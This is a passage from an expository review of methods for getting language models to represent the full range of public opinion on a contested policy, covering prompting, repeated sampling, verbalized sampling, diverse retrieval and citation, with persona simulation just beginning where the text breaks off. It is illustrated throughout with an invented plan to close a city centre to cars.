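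Average distance is a poor substitute for coverage, though. Even without special instruction, the models' answers to each question contained 338 extracted opinions on average. If the instruction had added the objection from freedom to every answer, the average distance might hardly have moved. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports a modest gain, from 21.0 to 27.3, on a measure closer to coverage when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked explicitly for the range. Mundada and colleagues found that models leave out opposing views when the prompt includes the user's own opinion, so users who want the full range would do better to omit it.

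### A numbered list with reasons

A more structured prompt is "List the distinct positions people hold on closing the city centre to private cars. Number them, and give the main reason that the holders of each position would give." A model can't easily satisfy this with a sentence saying there are good arguments on both sides. The list also makes omissions easier to spot. But if the prompt fixes the number of positions, the model has to merge some when the number is too low and pad the list when it's too high.

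Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on recent frontier models in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 195 debates from the *New York Times*, in which 1,039 invited writers had answered contested questions with short essays. For each debate, they told models from five companies to write as many essays as there had been human writers, all in one response, and to vary the central claims as widely as possible. A judge model labelled which main arguments were substantially the same, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 93 per cent of the pairs they checked.

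A typical model recovered only 50 to 55 per cent of the human writers' distinct main arguments. When Kim and colleagues pooled the essays from all five models, the figure rose to 73.9 per cent. The pooled essays included 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several writers had made but only 67.8 per cent of those that a single writer had made. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, four of the five models recovered the argument that hand-washing saves lives, but only one recovered the argument that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

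Memorised essays don't seem to explain the pattern. The models recovered 53.8 per cent of the human main arguments in six recent *Boston Review* debates, most of which were published after the training data of three of the models ended.

The models also added arguments that none of the writers had made. Between 48 and 60 per cent of a model's main arguments overlapped substantially with a human one, which is a rough measure of validity. Gemini's essays were more varied than the human ones by the paper's measure, with 82 per cent of main arguments unique within a debate compared with 65 per cent for people. Yet they included only 55 per cent of the human arguments, so a model can produce varied arguments without covering the views that people express.

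These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The average debate had only about five writers, so an argument that none of them made may still have many supporters. A second panel of five writers would also have missed some of the first panel's arguments, particularly those that only one person made. The test does show that a set of essays can look diverse and still omit many arguments.

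### Naming the values first

Another approach is to have the model name the values at stake before it lists positions, with a prompt such as "Name the values that matter in deciding whether to close the city centre to private cars. For each value, state the position that someone who puts it first might take, and why." The values might include safety, access for disabled people, livelihoods and freedom from interference. Naming freedom could lead the model to include an objection that it would otherwise leave out.

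*How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests a related method, criteria-based prompting. The prompt gives a statement, such as "the city should close its centre to private cars", and asks for as many opinions as possible from different people. Each opinion must include "agree" or "disagree", a few words naming the criteria that matter to the person, and a reason. For example, a model might answer "disagree", name "livelihoods" as the criterion, and give the loss of customers who come by car as the reason.

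Hayati and colleagues compared this with a free-form prompt that was identical except that it didn't ask for criteria. They used 500 statements about social norms ("It's okay to have privacy") and 67 claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The models ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and included Llama 3 and Mixtral. All are now outdated, but few later studies isolate the effect of this kind of prompt as cleanly.

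When the prompt contained a worked example with ten opinions, asking for criteria increased the diversity of reasons mostly for the weaker models. On the Change My View claims, the average embedding distance between reasons rose from 0.153 to 0.205 for GPT-3. It rose only from 0.370 to 0.378 for GPT-4, which could be chance, and fell slightly for Llama 3. Five worked examples gave less diverse reasons than one, apparently because the models followed the examples closely.

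Without a worked example, GPT-4 scored lower when asked to name criteria (0.241) than when not asked (0.267). Hayati and colleagues suspect that the request confused the model. Newer models probably handle structured requests better, but this result gives little reason to expect that adding only "and name the criteria" to a prompt will help.

The output format may also limit how much the criteria affect the answer. *AutoJourn* (2026), a paper on automated journalism, reproduces the prompt with a format that puts the stance first, the criteria second and the reason last. A model writes its answer in order, so it chooses a stance before it lists any criteria, and the criteria can then shape only the reason. The format also puts every position on one of two sides, as with the arguments on Kialo. The two-step prompt at the start avoids both problems, but Hayati and colleagues' results don't show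 how well it works.

### Asking what is missing

A model's first list seldom includes every view it can produce. The user can then ask, "Which positions that people hold on closing the centre are missing from this list?" and repeat the question until the model adds no new views.

Hayati and colleagues call their version step-by-step recall. They had GPT-4 give one opinion on a statement, used it as a template, and asked for more opinions in steps of three until there were 20. To count the new ideas, they had GPT-4 group criteria words with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness". For social norms, the median statement had 8 groups among the opinions that agreed and 7 among those that disagreed. Change My View claims had 7 on each side. Hate speech labelling produced 4 groups for "hate" and 5 for "not hate", while story continuation produced 20 groups.

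They interpret these results as showing that the model reaches a saturation point, where it runs out of new opinions, and that it does so sooner on less subjective tasks. The evidence for a firm ceiling is rather weak. They stopped at 20 opinions, and they acknowledge that the curves may not look as if they have levelled off by then. The groups also represent values rather than positions, so 15 groups don't mean 15 viewpoints. For example, GPT-4's first reason for agreeing that it's good to be a hard worker came with three criteria: productivity, success and goals.

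To compare GPT-4 with people, Hayati and colleagues paid crowd workers to write at least three opinions on each side of 167 of the statements. One worker usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, but two or more together tended to match or exceed it. All the workers who wrote about a Change My View claim produced a combined average of 10.6 groups for agreeing and 11.0 for disagreeing, compared with 7.9 and 8.3 for GPT-4. The paper describes this as on par with people, which seems generous to the model if the standard is the range of opinion in a whole city. The workers were mostly white and had bachelor's degrees, so a broader group might have widened their lead over GPT-4. The comparison covers only the quantity of opinions, and the researchers say they did not assess how similar the opinions are to those people hold in the real world.

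Yao offers newer evidence that follow-up questions help. After each model's first answer, Yao gave it two neutral prompts, such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?" The spread of opinions increased for all seven models, and later turns kept adding opinions even after the average distance between them had stopped rising. A general instruction to be diverse had almost no effect in the same study, so asking a second question seems more useful than writing a more elaborate first one.

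Knowing when to stop is harder, because a model may present a rewording as a new position. In the counting test by Nie and colleagues, models often counted too many opinions even though the prompt explicitly told them to count different wordings of the same stance as one opinion. A model that makes this mistake could extend a list almost indefinitely without adding a view. Stopping too early is harder to detect, because a model that replies that nothing is missing may just have run out of views it can recall.

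### Sampling many answers and grouping them

A program can also send the same question many times, each time in a new conversation. For example, it might send "Should the city close its centre to private cars? Give one position and the main reason for it" 50 times. Another model, or a clustering program that uses embeddings, then groups the answers, and each group becomes one entry in the list.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly produces a range of views only if its answers vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* paired 20 opinion survey questions with five personas each and asked each of the 100 combinations 50 times. In 57 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time, so 50 calls would give the same position as one call at 50 times the cost. In 80, one answer made up more than 90 per cent of the total.

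Longer answers leave more room for variation. When Yao split the answers to an ordinary prompt into two random halves, about 30 per cent of the opinion groups in one half had no close match in the other. Some of these were probably rewordings of opinions in the other half, because the grouping relied on embeddings, but the result suggests that a second batch of answers can add new opinions.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human responses a large sample of model text covers. Their tasks concern ideas and stories, not political opinions: listing uses for a rope, naming ten words as different in meaning as possible, and writing a short piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. They embedded a set of human responses H and an equally large set of model responses M, and counted two responses as close if they were at most ε apart.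 They set ε to the median distance from a human response to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour.

The two metrics are

LLM-Cov = |{h ∈ H : d(h, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

IBR = |{m ∈ M : d(m, H) ≤ ε}| / |M|

where d(h, M) is the distance from a human response *h* to the nearest model response, and d(m, H) is the distance from a model response *m* to the nearest human one. LLM Coverage (LLM-Cov) is therefore the share of human responses that have a model response close by. The In-Boundary Rate (IBR) is the share of model responses that have a human response close by.

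Yang and colleagues illustrate this with four human uses for a rope: lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, create a swing, and wear it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The first suggestion matches two of the human uses and the second matches one, so LLM-Cov is 3/4. Two of the model's three suggestions have a human match, so IBR is 2/3. The metrics resemble coverage and validity, but they count individual responses rather than distinct viewpoints, so if a hundred people suggest a swing, one model response can cover all hundred.

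They also scored a second set of people against the first, which gives a fair standard for a sample of that size. The model figures below are averages over five open models at two temperatures.

| Task | LLM-Cov, models | LLM-Cov, people | IBR, models | IBR, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.899 |

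The models' responses were plausible but narrow. They fell within the human range slightly more often than other people's responses did, but covered only about 40 to 53 per cent as much of that range. The gap was widest for unusual responses. The fan fiction passages that one model missed were more likely to have characters from outside the series and fragmentary sentences, while those it reached had more familiar names and places.

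Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage on the rope task from 0.208 to 0.495, while IBR fell from 0.971 to 0.917. This doesn't contradict Yao's result, because Yao started at a temperature of 0.7 and measured opinions. Adding models to the pool brought diminishing gains, and the pool still covered less than a single human sample of fixed size.

The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and most came out in 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The fan fiction comparison is also uneven, since the models wrote complete stories to order and the human texts came from an online archive. Annotators found clearly similar events in only 32 per cent of the story pairs counted as matches, compared with clearly similar uses in 77 per cent of matched pairs on the rope task, so coverage of the stories may be even lower than 0.467. These results don't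 give a figure for the car question, but they suggest which views repeated sampling would miss. A model would probably produce "exempt disabled people and deliveries" long before an unusual reason for rejecting the plan.

### Asking for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers at once and a probability for each. For the car question, the prompt could be "Generate five responses to the question of whether the city should close its centre to private cars, each with its probability."

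The idea follows from Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why aligned models repeat themselves, which is that raters prefer familiar text, so training favours the most typical answer. They argue that what is typical depends on the request. If a user asks for one opinion, the most typical response is the most common opinion. If the user asks for a list, it is a list of related opinions, each with equal weight. If the user asks for opinions with probabilities, the most typical response should resemble the distribution that the base model learned. To check this, they had Claude 4 Sonnet list the US states with probabilities. The probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, whereas asking for one state at a time mostly produced California and Texas.

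On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting. In a test on poems with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, verbalized sampling kept 67 per cent of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24 per cent for direct prompting. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much from verbalized sampling as smaller ones.

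It is less clear how much of this comes from the probabilities. Human raters scored how diverse pairs of outputs were, from 1 to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 when the model listed several, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities seem to have mattered more there.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performs about the same as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. With GPT-4o and up to 50 answers per question, a plain request covered 89.8 per cent of the reference answers to a set of simple questions. The original verbalized sampling prompt, which puts its instruction in the system prompt, covered 68.6 per cent, and a plain request in the same place covered 68.1 per cent. So in this test, moving the instruction to the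 system prompt lowered coverage a great deal, while asking for probabilities made almost no difference.

None of the main tests by Zhang and colleagues concerned opinions on contested questions. The closest one simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Verbalized sampling brought the simulated donations closer to the amounts that real participants gave. This is evidence about behaviour in one situation and doesn't show that the method recovers the positions people hold on a policy.

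The probabilities are also easy to mistake for poll results. If the theory is right, a figure of 0.30 for "exempt disabled people and deliveries" reflects how often such text appears in the training data. People who write a lot online would therefore count for more than people who don't.

Zhang and colleagues' method lets users increase diversity by asking only for responses below a chosen probability. Suppose a model had learned the exact shares in the invented city's poll, and a user asked for five responses with probabilities below 0.15. Only the objection from freedom would qualify. The model would have to split it into five versions or invent four more positions, and either would lower the quality of the list.

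### Do the reasons belong to the people who hold the view?

The criteria words that Hayati and colleagues collected suggest that models can give different reasons for a view than the people who hold it. People who disagreed with statements about social norms most often used the criterion "personal growth", whereas all three models compared favoured "freedom" and "autonomy". GPT-4's most frequent criteria matched the most frequent human ones 46 per cent of the time for opinions that agreed with a statement and 40 per cent for opinions that disagreed. GPT-4 had also extracted the criteria from the human opinions, which would, if anything, make a match more likely.

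Kim and colleagues looked at supporting reasons in 16 debates where people and models had made the same main argument. Among people, 41.0 per cent of the reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent among models that received only the question. Instructing the models to be diverse raised their share to 22.9 per cent. The models tended to give general reasons that would fit many debates, while people more often mentioned specific cases or measures. On the car question, a furniture seller might say that customers can't carry a wardrobe home on the tram, while a model would be more likely to write that reduced access could affect local businesses.

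More detail in the prompt helped only somewhat. Kim and colleagues also gave each model a human writer's main argument, a short anonymised biography and a description of the writer's tone. When the same model wrote for different people with these details, 18.4 per cent of its reasons were unique on average, still less than half the human figure. A model that gives much the same reasons whoever it writes for is unlikely to be giving each person's own, although a unique reason isn't necessarily authentic and a common one may be what most people who hold the view would say.

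## Can searching for diverse sources supply the missing views?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts, called the corpus, and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. A model that never lists the objection from freedom on its own might include it if the search finds a letter to the local newspaper that raises it. The answer then depends less on what the model retained from training, and readers can follow a citation to see who holds a view.

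A system that answered the car question this way would work in five steps.

1. A language model writes search queries, such as "close city centre to cars" and "effect of car bans on shops".
2. A retriever, the program that does the searching, scores the passages in the corpus against each query and returns the best matches. Some retrievers count shared words, while others compare embeddings.
3. Another program reranks the matches, so that passages making the same point don't take up the whole list.
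4. A model identifies the position each passage takes and groups the passages that share one.
5. A model writes the answer and cites the passages behind each viewpoint.

If no query turns up a text that rejects the plan on grounds of freedom, the later steps can't put it back.

Chen, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*, turned much of this into a task that researchers can score. Given a claim such as "animals should have lawful rights", a system must find varied opinions for and against it and support each with a paragraph of evidence. Their dataset, PERSPECTRUM, has 907 claims from three debate websites, 11,164 opinions and 8,092 evidence paragraphs. Crowd workers checked the opinions and evidence. They also wrote 4,507 of the opinions as paraphrases, to make the same points harder to recognise, so far fewer of them are distinct. *PerspectroScope* (2019)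 describes an early working system of this kind that takes a user's claim and returns opinions with their stance and evidence.

Chen and colleagues compared people with BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each part of the task. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that are returned. F1 therefore roughly measures validity and coverage together. The simple method in the table is a search engine, except on stance, where it always answers "supports".

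| Part of the task | Simple method | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding opinions relevant to the claim | 40.0 | 50.8 | 72.5 |
| Deciding whether an opinion is for or against | 68.0 | 70.8 | 90.9 |
| Recognising two opinions as equivalent | 36.5 | 63.7 | 83.7 |
| Finding evidence for an opinion | 46.8 | 55.7 | 60.7 |

The scores for stance look close only because always answering "supports" finds every supporting opinion. That answer was right 51.6 per cent of the time, while BERT was right in 70.5 per cent of the cases where it answered "supports". Current models are far better at this, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the way errors accumulate across steps still matters. Chen and colleagues estimated overall performance by multiplying the scores for relevance, stance and evidence, which gives 40.0 for people. They report 17.5 for BERT, although the figures in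 their table multiply to about 20. If three steps each succeeded 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, about 27 per cent of views would still be affected by at least one error.

### Why the top results can favour one side

A retriever that ranks by relevance puts the passages that best match the query first. If the query is "the city should close its centre to cars", a passage that says the same thing is an excellent match. A proposal to charge drivers may share few words with the query and rank much lower, even though it answers the same question.

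*Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether retrievers favour one side when the query specifies neither. It used PERSPECTRUM claims with equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts. Across six retrievers, the top relevant result supported the claim 58.5 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 55.5 to 66.1 per cent. The texts were single sentences of about 11 words, so the figure might differ for longer articles.

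This bias is moderate. Someone who read ten results would probably see both sides, but a system that used only the top one or two would often miss one side. The test also covered only two sides, so it doesn't show how often a third position, such as "charge drivers instead", would reach the top.

In a second test, with equal numbers of news articles from left-wing, right-wing and centrist outlets, all six retrievers returned right-wing articles most often. Right-wing articles made up between 37.6 and 66.7 per cent of the results, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected from an unbiased retriever. The highest figure is probably based on very few articles, because that retriever's results were exactly one third left-wing and two thirds right-wing, with none from the centre.

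The wording of a query can also favour one side. *MillStone* (2025), which tests how models respond to one-sided and balanced sets of arguments, uses 107 debates from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against. Even there, one of the questions is "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" *MillStone* used a language model to reword the questions neutrally. On the car question, a search for "car ban" would probably find more critics than one for "car-free centre", because people tend to choose the term that suits their view. A system that sends several differently worded queries is less exposed to this.

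Specific wording doesn't always help, though. Zhao and colleagues searched for news on a topic from a named country, in a corpus with equal numbers of articles from each country. With their best retriever, about 80 per cent of the top five results came from the right country when the query named Colombia or Brazil, but only about 20 per cent when it named France or Guatemala.

### Reranking for variety

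The best-known rule for making a list of results more varied is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998. It builds the list one passage at a time. At each turn it adds the passage *d* with the highest value of

MMR(d) = λ · Sim₁(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(d, s)

where Sim₁(d, q) is the passage's relevance to the query *q*, and Sim₂(d, s) is its similarity to a passage *s* that is already on the list. The maximum runs over all the passages on the list, so a new passage loses points for resembling any one of them. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the rule ranks by relevance alone.

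Suppose λ is 0.5 and passage A is already on the list: "Closing the centre to cars will bring shops more customers." Passage B has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to A. Passage C, which says that disabled residents need to drive to the clinic, has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 to A. Their scores are

B: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.025

C: 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

so C wins. This is the right result if B reads "Shops gain customers when a centre closes to cars", which only repeats A. But B might instead read "Closing the centre to cars will cost shops customers." The rule would then reject the shopkeepers' view because it uses the same words as the view it opposes. As Schaeffer and colleagues found, texts that express different ideas fairly often have similar embeddings.

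Changing the weight λ doesn't solve the problem. B scores higher than C when λ is above about 0.71, whether B opposes A or repeats it. The rule can also favour passages that differ because they are off topic. A history of the city's car parks with a relevance of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.15, the same as the passage about disabled residents.

One fix would be to apply the penalty only between passages that take the same position. The opposing version of B would then incur no penalty for resembling A. But the system would have to identify each passage's position before reranking, which could introduce errors.

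### Searching for each position

The system can also send a separate query for each position. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) did this with two positions when they built ConflictingQA, the set of disputed questions that Lake and colleagues used. For "Is aspartame safe?", a model wrote one query asserting that aspartame is safe and another asserting that it is harmful. The researchers then took up to 20 Google results for each query.

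The two searches returned many of the same pages, and a query such as "aspartame is safe" still brought up pages arguing that it isn't. This is to be expected, since writers who dispute a claim usually repeat it. Wan and colleagues had two language models label which side each page was on, and kept only the pages on which both agreed. This should make the labels more reliable, but it may also remove pages with qualified positions, such as "close the centre, but exempt disabled people and deliveries", because those are harder to label.

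Like Kialo's arguments, labels that allow only "yes" and "no" also group together opponents who want different things, so a system could find one objection and report that it had covered the opposition. Several tests of varied retrieval share this limit. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) takes 1,032 questions from Kialo, and 91 per cent of them are yes-or-no questions with one supporting statement and one opposing statement, which GPT-4 wrote. *PerSphere* (2024) includes 185 debates that each have two opposed claims, with two to four supporting points for each claim. The supporting points add detail, but a third option still has to fit under one of the two claims.

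Writing a query for each position also requires a list of positions. If the same model writes that list, the search will probably help most with views the model could already name. The model's queries are likely to miss the less common arguments, as the models' essays did in the test by Kim and colleagues. Search could still help if the first results mention unfamiliar positions and the system searches again for those.

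Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the retriever itself so that it would follow instructions such as "find a claim that opposes the argument", where changing one or two words reverses the request. They gave each retriever both versions of a request and checked whether the right text was in the top five results. A retriever that found the right text for "supports" but not for "opposes" scored 50 per cent on that claim. The best retriever, SimCSE, scored 52.1 per cent on PERSPECTRUM and averaged 44.3 per cent over six datasets. It had been trained partly on natural language inference, which may have helped it recognise disagreement. TART, a retriever trained to follow instructions, scored only 9.2 per cent on PERSPECTRUM.

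Their remedy needs no further training. It takes the embedding of the query, **q**, and the embedding of the words that name the perspective, **p**, and computes

q_p = q − (q · p / ‖p‖²) p

The method can treat the passage embeddings in the same way. Zhao and colleagues describe this as emphasising the perspective, but the formula as printed removes the part of the query in the direction of **p**. For example, if **q** is (3, 4) and **p** is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The average score rose only from 44.3 to 46.4.

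They also had GPT-3.5 write essays on 30 topics with an assigned stance and measured how well the tone of the essays correlated with that stance. The correlation was 0.161 without retrieval, −0.024 with passages from ordinary SimCSE, and 0.209 with passages from the modified version. Passages from the wrong side thus seem to have made the model less likely to follow the assigned stance. But tone is a poor proxy for stance, since an essay in favour of closing the centre might sound negative because it discusses road deaths. The paper also marks 0.161 and 0.209 as statistically significant, but with only 30 essays, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be significant by the usual test.

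A retriever that interpreted "opposes" perfectly could find better texts for the views already on the list, but someone would still have to name the missing ones.

### Letting different angles suggest the questions

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that gets its perspectives from existing Wikipedia articles. A model lists topics related to the one it has to write about, and the system collects the tables of contents of the Wikipedia articles on those topics. The model uses these to derive five perspectives, such as that of an event planner for an article on an Olympic opening ceremony, and a sixth that covers basic facts.

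For each perspective, the model then plays both a writer and an expert in a conversation of up to five rounds. The writer asks a question, and the expert breaks it into search queries, reads the results and answers from them. The answer can prompt a further question. After the conversations, the model drafts an outline from its own knowledge, revises it using the search results, and writes each section with citations. On the car question, a writer with a transport planner's perspective might ask what happens to traffic outside the centre, and the expert's answer might mention a charge that nobody had thought to search for.

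Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 recent Wikipedia topics. It collected an average of 99.83 different sources per article, compared with 54.36 when the model was given no perspectives and 39.56 when it wrote all its questions at once, without conversations. The total number of questions was the same in all three versions.

Nearly doubling the number of sources had much less effect on the outlines, which barely changed on two measures. When GPT-4 wrote the outlines, their similarity to the headings of the human-written article was 92.73 per cent with perspectives and 92.39 per cent without. They included 45.91 per cent of the names in the human headings with perspectives and 42.70 per cent without. Headings are a coarse test of viewpoints, though, because a heading such as "Reactions" could cover one opinion or ten.

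Ten experienced Wikipedia editors also compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of a simpler search system. They rated STORM's coverage 4.00 out of 7 on average and the simpler system's 3.58, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.084). Seven of the ten said STORM's articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", and Shao and colleagues attribute this to the bias and tone of the internet sources.

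STORM's perspectives are angles for research, and people with the same angle can disagree. Two shopkeepers might both ask how a closure would affect sales, one expecting a rise and the other a fall. STORM doesn't check that both answers end up in the article. It also filters out sources that break Wikipedia's reliability rules, which is sensible for facts but would probably exclude the forum posts and personal blogs where many residents give their opinions.

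The searching also takes many queries. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research overviews, includes STORM as a comparison. It runs STORM with three perspectives, three rounds per perspective and up to three queries per round. At 15 results per query, that allows up to 405 results for one topic, before removing duplicates.

### Giving every document a turn

Even when a search finds documents for every view, the model can leave some of them out of its answer. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *MoDS* in which GPT-4 received six documents on expanding the European Union but cited only three, most of which favoured expansion. Their system uses the format of a panel discussion to make sure that it considers each document.

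In MoDS, each document has its own "speaker", a call to a language model that receives only passages from that document. The system takes the three most relevant passages from each document as a short biography of its speaker, and a model uses these biographies to plan the topics. For each topic, a moderator model chooses the relevant speakers and writes a question for each one. A speaker retrieves up to three passages relevant to its question and lists the points in them that support "yes" and those that support "no". The system records all of this in an outline by topic and document number, and a model summarizes the outline.

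On the car question, the moderator might ask one speaker for a retailers' report about lost sales and another for a disability group's letter about access. A single query such as "effects of closing the centre" could miss the relevant paragraph in both documents.

Balepur and colleagues tested MoDS on 290 sets of web pages from ConflictingQA and 183 sets from Debatepedia, a debate website. Each set had about ten documents. The table gives the Debatepedia results for summaries with three topics. Imbalance is 0 when the cited documents are evenly split between "yes" and "no". In a separate study, 76 people compared 20 outputs per dataset and rated their balance from 1 to 5.

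| System | Documents cited in summary | Documents cited per paragraph | Imbalance of summary | Balance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 0.209 | 3.55 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 79% | 36% | 0.091 | 3.70 |
| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 0.070 | 4.03 |

All the systems used the same version of GPT-4 and wrote about the same number of sentences, so MoDS did not gain from length. Readability also stayed about the same. The separate speakers seem to matter most. On the Debatepedia sets, the average outline had 25.5 points drawn from 78 per cent of the documents with separate speakers, compared with 11.6 points from 46 per cent when one prompt handled all the documents together.

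These figures count documents, so they don't measure coverage of viewpoints. If eight of ten documents support closing the centre completely, a summary could cite all eight and still express only one view. It could also cite 90 per cent of the documents while omitting the only one that contains an objection based on freedom. This test can't measure all the ways views disappear when a model merges texts, and MoDS addresses only the loss caused by ignored documents.

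The balance score has a similar weakness because it rewards an even split between "yes" and "no" regardless of the evidence or support for each. This invites the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues warn about. Balepur and colleagues try to prevent it by using only questions where both answers are equally valid. They also report a second score that compares the split among the cited documents with the actual split in the set, and MoDS does well on that too.

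MoDS starts with documents already collected from both sides, so its results don't show that search finds the missing views. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished answer more directly. Its dataset has 2,941 debatable questions, each with several human-checked partial answers from different perspectives. One score measures how well an answer covers those perspectives, and another measures whether it acknowledges that the question is open to debate.

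Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and retrieval-augmented methods on DebateQA. The models were generally good at recognising that a question was debatable, but varied considerably in how many perspectives they covered. They recognised debate better than the models Fane and Surdeanu tested on disputed factual claims, perhaps because such claims look settled while DebateQA's questions are openly debatable.

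Search can even narrow what a weaker model writes. In the STORM study, GPT-3.5's outlines scored 80.23 per cent on heading similarity when the model relied on its own knowledge, but 73.59 per cent when it also had search results for the topic. GPT-4's score rose slightly, from 87.66 to 89.55 per cent. Shao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 struggled with unorganised material in its prompt. Newer models handle long prompts better, so this may be less of a problem now.

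### How often do citations fail to support the text?

The strongest argument for search is that it can make answers more faithful to the views people express. A model that lists views from memory can invent a reason for the shopkeepers. If it cites their association's letter instead, the reader can check the reason against the letter. Search only has this advantage if the cited text supports what the answer says.

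In STORM's articles, the citations fully supported 84.83 per cent of sentences, according to a small language model used as a judge. Among the unsupported sentences, Shao and colleagues found mostly faulty inferences and inaccurate paraphrases, with few outright inventions. For contested questions, an inaccurate paraphrase may be a more serious fault than an invention. For example, an answer might cite a shopkeeper who wrote "we need deliveries before ten" as evidence that shopkeepers oppose the closure, which the shopkeeper didn't say.

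Balepur and colleagues report much lower error rates. Between 92.7 and 99.7 per cent of citations were accurate across the systems they compared, and MoDS scored between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent. Their summaries were only a few paragraphs long and drew on about ten documents each, while STORM's articles were long and drew on about a hundred sources. The judgements of the entailment model that checked the citations matched people's in only 87 per cent of 200 test cases, so its mistakes could easily be more common than the 1 or 2 per cent of errors it found in MoDS. Both studies used GPT-4 to write the text, so current research systems may have quite different error rates.

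A citation can also pass this check without representing anyone's view. Balepur and colleagues show part of an outline on whether electric vehicles benefit individuals and governments. The "yes" side includes the statement that General Motors chose lead-acid batteries for durability and reliability. The source may well support this statement, in which case an entailment model comparing the two would accept it, but a supporter of electric cars would hardly give it as a reason. The labels are also unreliable, since GPT-4 chose correctly between "yes" and "no" only 80 per cent of the time.

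MoDS also prompts each speaker for points on both sides, so it may present an opponent's account of a view as the case for that view. For example, a leaflet in favour of closing the centre might include the line "some traders fear change", and the system could cite this as the case against closure. A stricter system would label whether each passage's author is arguing for a position or only reporting it, and give priority to texts by people who hold the view.

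*Beyond True or False* (2025) uses search to find the perspectives within a collection of research papers and links each one to several segments of text. Human annotators found that most perspectives had support from at least one linked segment. Having several segments per perspective makes it easier to notice an odd paraphrase. The links also allow an estimate of how much of the collection supports each perspective, but a share of published papers is weak evidence of how many people agree.

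### Which sources shape the answer?

Even a model that cites accurately must weigh its sources against each other. Wan and colleagues studied this by giving models a disputed question with two paragraphs, one for "yes" and one for "no", and asking for a one-word answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of pairings in which the model gives that paragraph's answer. If a paragraph for "yes" faces ten different paragraphs for "no" and the model answers "yes" seven times, its win rate is 0.7. The researchers tested each pair in both orders because models can favour whichever text comes first or last.

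Paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's tended to win more often for every model except GPT-4. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made them less convincing. Adding an opening line that gave the question as the text's topic raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence.

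The test used models from 2023 and forced them to choose a side. A model writing an answer that covers several views can include both paragraphs, so a low win rate doesn't mean that a view would be left out, though it could get less space or be stated more weakly. A campaign that uses the question's wording on its web page might therefore benefit twice, because a retriever ranks the page higher and the model then relies on it more. Giving each document its own speaker, as MoDS does, limits the second advantage because each document contributes its points before they are combined into one text.

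Better ranking can't make up for the scarcity of some views in published text. In the invented city, the retailers' association and the cycling campaign probably have websites, and the council has a report on air quality. A care worker who drives between patients may have complained only to her colleagues. Unless someone else has written about her view, the search has no text to find. Adding forums and local newspapers to the corpus would bring in more residents' views, but people who post online are only some of those the plan affects.

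## Do simulated people express what real groups believe?

A search can't find the view of a care worker who has complained about the car plan only to her colleagues. But a user can tell a model to answer as a care worker who drives between patients, and it will readily do so. Simulation repeats this for many imagined people, in four steps.

1. Someone decides whom to simulate, for example a shopkeeper, a wheelchair user, a cyclist and a care worker.
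2. They write a persona for each one, which is a description that goes into the model's prompt.
3. The model answers the question under each persona, preferably in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the next.
4. A person or another model merges the answers into one text.

The choice of personas limits which views appear, because a list without a care worker is unlikely to produce a care worker's view. The model also relies on the same training for every persona. A persona can lead the model to include something it would otherwise leave out, but it adds new information about care workers only if its description contains information that came from them.

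### Four kinds of persona

The simplest persona is a demographic or ideological label, such as "You are a conservative shopkeeper aged 55." It does not describe what such people think, so the model relies on associations learned in training.

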